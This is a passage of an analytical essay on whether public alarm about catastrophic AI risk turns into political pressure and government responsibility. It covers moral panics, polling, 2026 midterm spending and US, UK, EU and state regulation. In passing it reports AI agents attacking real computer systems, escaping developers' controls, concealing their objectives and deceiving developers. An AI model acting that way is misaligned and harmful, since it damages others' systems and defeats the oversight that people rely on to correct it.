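A sudden rise in alarm may mean that people have noticed a real danger, or that they are frightening each other. Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for a short burst of intense public hostility towards something that people come to see as a much bigger threat than it is. New media technologies have often set off such panics. The psychologist Amy Orben argues that politicians respond to each panic by funding research, researchers start from scratch instead of building on work about earlier technologies, and then the next technology sets off a new panic.

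Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for a panic over ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They surveyed the same group of adults repeatedly between January and October 2023 and analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles from those months. The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 percent. Coverage rose at first, then fell, ending slightly lower overall. Articles did not become more negative, and respondents became slightly more positive about ChatGPT's effect on society.

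On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.54 in July and August. The dip coincided with the pause letter and had mostly gone by the summer, even though the extinction statement had come out in between. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT got the question, so the groups who answered weren't identical, and the letter may have had nothing to do with the dip.

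News did affect what people knew. The researchers' model predicts that, among people who hadn't heard of ChatGPT, 54 percent of heavier news readers would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of lighter readers. But the tone of the articles had no measurable effect on readers' opinions. Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for why they found no panic. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it affects highly skilled workers more than children. Journalists and governments may have learned to respond more calmly. Or the panic may not have happened yet.

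The study is better evidence about a popular product than about AI catastrophe, since the researchers searched only for articles that mentioned ChatGPT. The respondents also came from an online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than other people. The study is still useful evidence that a burst of alarming news doesn't automatically alarm the public.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained in 1999 how alarm can spread without new evidence, in a process they called an availability cascade. Someone voices a fear and others repeat it, which makes the danger come to mind more easily and so seem more likely. Some people join in because they assume that so many others must know something, and some keep their doubts to themselves to avoid looking callous or foolish. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can start a cascade on purpose.

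Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and that people are twice as likely to warn of a real danger as a false one. Three independent warnings should raise the 10 percent to 47 percent. If all three people got the idea from the same television report, their warnings count as only one and should raise the 10 percent to 18 percent. A listener who mistakes them for independent warnings will become far too worried.

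Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump. Residents' fears became national news in 1978 and helped produce the federal Superfund law of 1980. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence that the chemicals had harmed the residents was weak.

The alarm of September 2026 had some features of a cascade. Coxon's posts spread overnight, and many stories relied on the same few executives and employees. But it also had independent sources, including METR's access to Anthropic's internal data and an attack by OpenAI's agents on real computer systems. A cascade can also spread a true belief, so finding one doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

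The same process can keep people quiet. Someone who fears sounding absurd won't mention AI extinction, and the silence makes the idea seem more absurd to others. The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted to end this silence among experts. Wiener's theory of neglect and the theory of availability cascades both start from the availability heuristic, but the first applies before people have begun talking about a risk and the second applies once they have.

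### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics think AI catastrophe gets far too much publicity. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the technology industry of persuading the press to repeat "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", though he still expects hasty adoption of bad AI to kill people. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, makes the milder complaint that the coverage left readers without enough answers. Bonilla suspects a media campaign to help AI companies capture their regulators, so the complaint comes from both left and right.

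A more specific charge is that the talk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Nature* made it in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

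If this is right, people who read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people, half of them British, in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

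The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple testing.

| Participants' rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
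| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a big impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale and, if anything, raised worry about present harms too. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of them would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

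This is good evidence that individual readers can worry about more than one kind of AI harm. But participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from seeing weeks of news about the apocalypse. Hoes cautiously concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

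Distraction could also happen in newsrooms, legislatures and funding bodies, which have limited time and money, and surveys of readers would not detect it there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. Hilgartner and Bosk's theory also allows for this kind of distraction, but a story about AI extinction might replace one about football or the budget rather than one about biased algorithms.

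The evidence gives little support to this version either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. The news study by Allaham and colleagues also counts against it, since existential risk made up under a tenth of the risk coverage in North America and Europe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers six countries, found that left-leaning American outlets gave the most prominence to socioeconomic and environmental risks, and right-leaning ones to misuse and malicious actors. Loss of control was not the most prominent risk in either group. All of this evidence predates the coverage of September 2026, when the distraction claim was most plausible.

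### What could keep attention on AI, and what could end it

AI is better placed to hold public attention than most issues that Downs studied. Companies release new models every few months, and each release or accident gives journalists a reason to return to the subject. People also use AI every day, so it can't drop out of sight as a distant war or a famine can. Concern about jobs, schools or electricity prices may also sustain interest in catastrophe, since Downs noted that parts of a fading problem can become attached to a newer one.

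These advantages keep AI in the news, but the coverage may not be about catastrophe, since journalists can easily cover a new model as a product. People may also worry less about a technology they use regularly. Americans eat genetically modified food every day without thinking about its risks, and weak survey evidence suggests that frequent AI users worry a little less about AI.

Nuclear war is the most worrying precedent, because it too threatens everyone. The historian Paul Boyer found that 64 percent of Americans named it as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964. The two superpowers had signed a treaty in 1963 that banned most nuclear tests, but they kept their weapons and built more. Boyer thought the treaty had given people the illusion that the risk was smaller, and that the Vietnam War had drawn activists' attention away. Interest revived in the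 early 1980s and faded again when the Cold War ended. A voluntary accord or a hotline could calm worries about AI in the same way without making it much safer.

Warnings that don't come true could also wear people out. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in places with a higher rate of recent false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. In two well-known scenarios, AI surpasses people at all valuable work in 2027. If 2027 passes without this happening, many people will conclude that the worriers were wrong.

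That conclusion would often be a mistake. If the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is 15 percent, which is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, there is an 85 percent chance that it doesn't and that people remember the warning as a false alarm. Tornado forecasters can show their skill over thousands of warnings. AI researchers get only one attempt at forecasting extinction, but they can build a record by forecasting smaller things, such as when models will learn to conceal their objectives.

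### What data would decide it

Downs said the stages vary in length, which makes his theory hard to refute. A supporter can treat any dip in attention as the fourth stage and any long period of interest as the second. A fair test needs a prediction made in advance and a measure of attention to AI catastrophe that is separate from attention to AI in general.

The most useful measure would be the monthly share of articles in a fixed set of news outlets that are about AI catastrophe, from 2022 onwards. Suppose the share is 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary month, rises to 10 in 1,000 after an accident, and then settles at 2 in 1,000. If later accidents of similar size bring peaks of 6 and then 3, people are getting tired of the subject. If the share settles at 4 and then 8 after those accidents, attention is growing in steps, as it did for sustainable development. Polling the same people twice a year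 on how worried they were, and how much priority they gave the problem, would show whether readers' views followed the coverage.

A clear fall in attention wouldn't prove that people had grown bored. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compares the public to a thermostat, because people ask for less government action once they get more of it. If governments brought in strict testing and the number of serious accidents dropped, people would have good reason to think less about AI. Researchers would therefore need to compare attention with a measure of the danger, such as the results of independent tests for dangerous abilities or how often AI agents escape their developers' controls.

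## Why voters' concern does or does not become political pressure

Alarm in the news helps prevent a catastrophe only if it changes what politicians do. Politicians respond less to concern (how worried people say they are when asked about a risk) than to salience (how high the issue ranks among the things people think about and vote on). Catastrophe-neglect theory predicts that voters will worry about AI but vote on other issues. Politicians winning or losing office over AI safety before any disaster would be evidence against this prediction, and the US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first good opportunity to look for such cases.

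### How a worried majority loses

Voters don't see the disasters that a law prevents. Suppose the chance of a serious AI disaster is 2 percent a year and a new law would halve it. Over a four-year term, the law lowers the chance from about 8 percent to about 4 percent. In about 92 terms out of 100, there would have been no disaster even without the law, and in the four or so where the law prevents one, voters still see nothing happen. They do notice what the law costs. This helps explain Healy and Malhotra's finding that American voters rewarded relief spending after natural disasters but not spending on preparedness. Politicians' incentives are even worse for the largest AI catastrophes, which might leave no survivors to receive relief.

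The economist Mancur Olson gave another reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Large groups with a common interest often fail to organise because their members free-ride, while small groups with a lot at stake organise easily. An AI company that spends $10 million on lobbying for a 10 percent chance of stopping a rule that would cost it $200 million has an expected net gain of $10 million. The public also has a lot at stake, since on Jones's figures removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. But a letter to Congress with a one-in-a-million chance of securing a law that removes the risk is worth only ten cents to the person who writes it.

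A candidate can lose votes by siding with the majority on an issue if more people in the minority would switch candidates over it. Suppose 730 of 1,000 voters worry about AI, but only 5 of them would switch candidates over it. Another 20 voters have jobs or investments that depend on AI, and 10 of them would switch to protect those. A candidate who sides with the 730 gains 5 votes and loses 10. Political scientists often explain the strength of the American gun lobby this way.

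### Concern at 73 percent, salience at 1 percent

Every month Gallup asks about a thousand Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. People can name more than one. The table shows some results from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for summer 2026.

| Answer | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, poor leadership | 28% | 25% | 30% |
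| High cost of living, inflation | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| The economy in general | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Immigration | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Unemployment, jobs | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Environment, pollution, climate change | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Advancement of computers, technology | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

In September, about 1 percent of people gave Gallup an answer about technology, while 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The 1 percent may be too high a figure for AI, since the technology category is broader, or too low, since Gallup could have filed someone who feared losing a job to AI under unemployment. Many people probably answered before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, since the interviews began on September 1 and Gallup's September polls usually last two or three weeks. But technology had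 been at the bottom of the list all year. In the seven months to July, Gallup (2026) recorded it at 1 percent only in April.

Climate change scored no higher than AI, despite decades of treaties, scientific panels and mass marches, so a score of 1 percent doesn't mean that people think a problem is imaginary. If every American considered AI the fourth most important problem, hardly anyone would name it. But politicians see much the same list. Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that, just before the election, voters called the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran the most important issues.

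### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigners who worry about extinction have to decide whether to talk about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give everything high marks.

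Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last with most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three tendencies are well documented, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their paper has no experiment showing that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

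Persuasion researchers are wary of this kind of test because people are poor judges of what will persuade them. In 2018 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between messages and found that the message people expected to be more persuasive actually was in only 58 percent of them, little better than chance. A ranking also has to put some message last, even if every message on the list would move people. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines did raise concern.

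The test also has smaller problems. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down its average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The researchers had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, so the test confirmed a strategy they already favoured. A better test would show each person one message at random and then count the petitions signed.

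I would still expect the broad result to hold up, since it fits the Gallup figures and almost everything psychologists know about vividness.

But two details complicate the advice to talk about jobs and avoid catastrophe. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw AI as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. And messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those messages were also about catastrophe, since AI catastrophe includes mass death through misuse.

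### What the AI industry's money bought

As Olson would predict, the companies with most to lose from regulation organised early. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Supporters of a national rulebook argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

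Olson's theory fits the next step less well, because the industry split. A rival network, Public First, formed to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. This opposition came largely from people who also build AI, rather than from the worried public organising itself.

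The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of it was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's total. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

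Leading the Future failed if it wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat. It may still have shown other legislators the political risk of writing an AI law, but the election results aren't evidence either way. Super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry used the same approach in 2024, punishing opponents and rewarding friends in both parties.

After the primaries, the networks spent more cautiously. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was, though lobbies often back safe candidates anyway, because winners write the laws. The most the networks spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

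Most Republicans in close races whom either network supported also lost. That is weak evidence about AI, because it was a bad year for Republicans generally, and Democrats won control of Congress. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, adds that both networks' advertisements largely avoided AI. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid it, but Public First did so too even though public opinion was on its side, presumably because its strategists also doubted that AI would change many votes.

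### Data centres, jobs and safety in the midterms

How much AI mattered to voters depends heavily on how pollsters asked:

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior congressional staff, April | Which three issues will matter most to voters? | AI or data centres 6%, inflation 93% |
| Voters, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | AI data centres 3% |
| Voters, after the election | What drove your vote? | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
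| Voters, exit polls | How much did data centres matter to your vote? | A crucial or major factor for more than half |

The staff survey is from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The October figure is from an NBC News poll, which Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses along with the exit polls. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what drove their votes, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

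These results are compatible. People often call an issue a major factor when they consider it alone, but it drops to the bottom when it competes with the cost of living. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on, but they hadn't voted for that policy.

Data centres had the clearest political effect where people could vote on them directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, most of which proposed bans, pauses or tighter zoning. Reason's count, the day after the election, was 39. Olson's theory explains this well, because a data centre's neighbours bear much of the burden, there are few enough of them to organise, and a ballot measure lets them vote on their complaint separately from everything else that affects their choice of candidate.

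The effect on races for office is much harder to establish. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll, publicised by the campaign group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. But Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so little distinguished them on the issue. Democrats in difficult races may also have been readier to try the issue. These results therefore don't show how data centres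 affected the vote.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican.

The evidence on jobs is weaker. Jobs were the strongest theme in the message test, but unemployment was not a leading worry at the time. It scored 1 percent in Gallup's September poll, the same as technology. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that voters felt the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing.

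None of these polls measured how many people based their vote on the risk of catastrophe. The Manhattan primary came closest to testing this, but both leading candidates campaigned on safety. One sponsor of a safety law lost to another safety advocate, so the race doesn't show that voters punished or rewarded support for safety.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the year's most ambitious AI bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI systems already in use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive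 self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), a September poll found that 68 percent of voters supported the bill. Support for a bill depends heavily on the summary respondents hear and on who pays for the poll, so the figure is best compared with results from questions that offered alternatives. In both Quinnipiac's poll and Politico's, fewer than half of respondents wanted a halt. The 68 percent probably reflects openness to strict rules more than a settled wish for a ban.

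Even if support is that high, a member of Congress who votes against the bill has little to fear from voters who rank AI below a dozen other problems. Some candidates tried to make AI a higher priority for voters. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a new cabinet-level agency and a ban on superintelligence, and called AI the most important issue of the election. He tied AI to jobs and affordability, which suggests that he didn't expect superintelligence to win votes by itself.

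### The same gap in other countries

The gap between concern and salience isn't limited to the United States. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health. All five countries are fairly rich democracies, and the survey came before the alarms of 2026.

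Outside the United States, concern about AI would probably have to compete mainly with concern about living standards. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers 107 countries and finds that people worldwide are most concerned about their national economy. The United States was one of only nine countries that put politics first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

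Governments sometimes act on issues with low salience. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without much demand from voters. When few voters are watching, officials, experts and lobbyists decide policy, and the result depends on which of them is strongest. Trippenbach and colleagues think that in the United States this favours the technology industry.

### What catastrophic risk gains and loses from everyday grievances

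Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners start with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, concern about chatbots that endanger children could lead to testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite environmental politics, in which separate complaints about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into a lasting agenda.

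American climate policy is probably the best precedent. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate spending law in the country's history, although few Americans name climate change as the top problem. Its sponsors built it around tax credits and manufacturing jobs and called it the Inflation Reduction Act, after one of the problems voters did name. Three years later, a new Congress ended many of the credits early. Tying the climate to everyday concerns got the law passed, but it didn't persuade enough voters to defend the climate provisions.

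Catastrophic AI risk would probably gain in the same way, since it attracts very few votes alone. What it could lose is control over the remedy, because the cheapest answer to a grievance often leaves the larger danger untouched:

| Grievance | Likely remedy | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres raise electricity bills | Companies pay for their own power | Almost none |
| Data centres spoil a neighbourhood | Local bans | Small, since companies can build elsewhere, unless bans become very common |
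| AI takes jobs | Retraining, benefits, taxes on automation | Small, though taxes could slow investment |
| Chatbots harm children | Age limits or testing before release | None from age limits, some from testing |
| Criminals use AI for hacking or weapons | Testing, security rules and limits on access | Direct |

Misuse is the most promising of these, because the rules that would stop a criminal would also stop some catastrophes. More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents, so campaigners could appeal to a concern many voters already have. But a campaign about misuse would leave out the danger that AI systems will act against their makers' intentions, which voters find hardest to picture.

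If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, it could also stall whenever Republicans hold power, as climate policy has. Data centres have not become a partisan issue so far, since majorities in both parties oppose having one nearby.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns could stall at symbolic measures such as parental controls, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new ability. Even a strong law on chatbots and children would only partly help with catastrophic risks. It could create an agency with the power to inspect models before release, but checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is very different from checking whether a model would conceal its objectives or help someone make a pathogen. Legislators would have to explicitly assign the agency to check for these catastrophic risks, and few of their voters would be asking for that.

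## Who in government is responsible for catastrophic AI risk

Legislators who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have to give the job to an agency, and agencies often have reasons not to want it. Catastrophe-neglect theory therefore predicts that governments will set up advisory bodies without powers, split duties between departments and learn of serious incidents late. A public body with the duty, power and budget to prevent a catastrophe would be evidence against the theory.

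### Why agencies leave some risks alone

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies protect their core task and often turn down work that could damage it, even if the work would bring a bigger budget. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug cases for years because he feared they would corrupt his agents.

Officials who fear blame also arrange their responsibilities so that someone else has to answer for failures, as Christopher Hood describes in *The Blame Game* (2011). But once an agency has a duty, fear of blame can make it strict. If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that kills people, its officials face hearings, while the families of patients who died waiting for a good drug rarely know whom to blame. The FDA therefore has a reason to be too cautious. An AI body that only gives advice escapes both kinds of blame,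 so officials may resist a duty that they would enforce strictly once they had it.

Risks that cut across departments are the easiest to neglect. CIA officers learned in early 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda member had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI didn't start looking for him until late August 2001, about two weeks before he helped hijack a plane. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the attacks fell into a gap between the agencies that watched foreign threats and those that watched domestic ones.

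Government responsibility for AI risk has several gaps. Health and security agencies would handle a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and cybersecurity agencies would handle one that breaks into a power grid. But there may be no agency responsible for a model that has escaped its developer's control and not yet harmed anyone. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, found that governments manage catastrophic risks one hazard at a time. The treaty against biological weapons, for instance, applies to small attacks as well as global ones, but has no system for checking compliance.

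Sundaram and Mani think it almost impossible to say with certainty who is responsible for global catastrophes, because none has happened. That seems too pessimistic, since legislators can assign responsibility in advance. In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for the safety of commercial reactors before any were operating, although it also gave the commission the job of promoting them.

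### What the American, British and European bodies can do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models that developers choose to share. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

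Trump signed an AI safety order on 2 June 2026. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), officials were alarmed in April when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

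This lack of power was deliberate. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved wanted compulsory testing, but David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, got a voluntary framework and a testing window of only 30 days. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so 30 days is short for an outside team learning how an unfamiliar model behaves.

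The officials finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the tests covered or what would happen if a model failed them. On 29 September, the day the companies signed their voluntary accord, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

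Other federal agencies have powers over the parts of AI that match their missions. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies in 2025 to hand over information about companion chatbots. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use. Neither agency is responsible for finding out whether a new model could escape control.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about six times as much money as its American counterpart at recent exchange rates, but it too depends on developers' cooperation. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the institute still has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Its influence comes from the quality of its testing, which gives companies a reason to let it test their models.

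The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The main dates are:

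| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by more than a year. The proposal did not change the date when enforcement against general-purpose models begins.

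Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers don't need a licence to release a model, so the Commission would usually act after release.

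| | Demand information | Order tests | Stop a release | Act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | No | No |
| White House testing framework | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No | No |
| EU AI Office, with the Commission | Yes | Yes | Not beforehand, but it can restrict or withdraw a model | Only through its ordinary procedure |
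| Authorities in California, New York and Illinois | Partly | Illinois will require audits | No | No |

In an emergency, presidents and ministers would have to use laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. British ministers can make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and a US president could try the Defense Production Act or a 1934 law that allows control of communications networks in wartime. Lawyers would probably argue over whether these laws cover a runaway AI system, and the government might not have time for that argument.

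### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress has tried to make somebody responsible for catastrophic risks in general. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years, and then to plan how to meet civilians' basic needs after such a disaster. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from "emerging technologies", which cover AI. Sundaram and Mani note that it is unclear how Congress chose the list.

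The department commissioned the assessment from the research organisation RAND, which published it in October 2024. RAND covered AI along with the five natural and human-made hazards that the Act named. It found that human activity tended to increase the risks from pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, and treated AI partly as something that could worsen the other dangers. It didn't find enough evidence to reliably quantify the risk from AI.

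Officials therefore had a duty to study AI catastrophe, which officials in most countries do not have. But the Act gave the job to FEMA, an emergency agency whose core task is to help after disasters. FEMA can store food and plan evacuations, but it has no say over how a company trains a model, so the Act covered assessing the risk but not preventing it. In March 2025 Trump signed an order shifting more responsibility for disaster preparedness to state and local governments, which are even less able to prepare for a global disaster.

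### Three state laws

States have gone further than Congress on prevention. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on catastrophic AI risk, even though free-riding should make states the least likely to act, since even California has only about half a percent of the world's people.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is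 what Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control or theft of a model's weights counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An AI agent breaking into a computer system without hurting anyone would usually not count.

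New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the payments news site The Paypers (November 2026). The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

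Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits are the most important addition in the three laws, because without them California relies on what companies publish about themselves. METR's reports on Anthropic show the kinds of problems an outside reviewer can catch.

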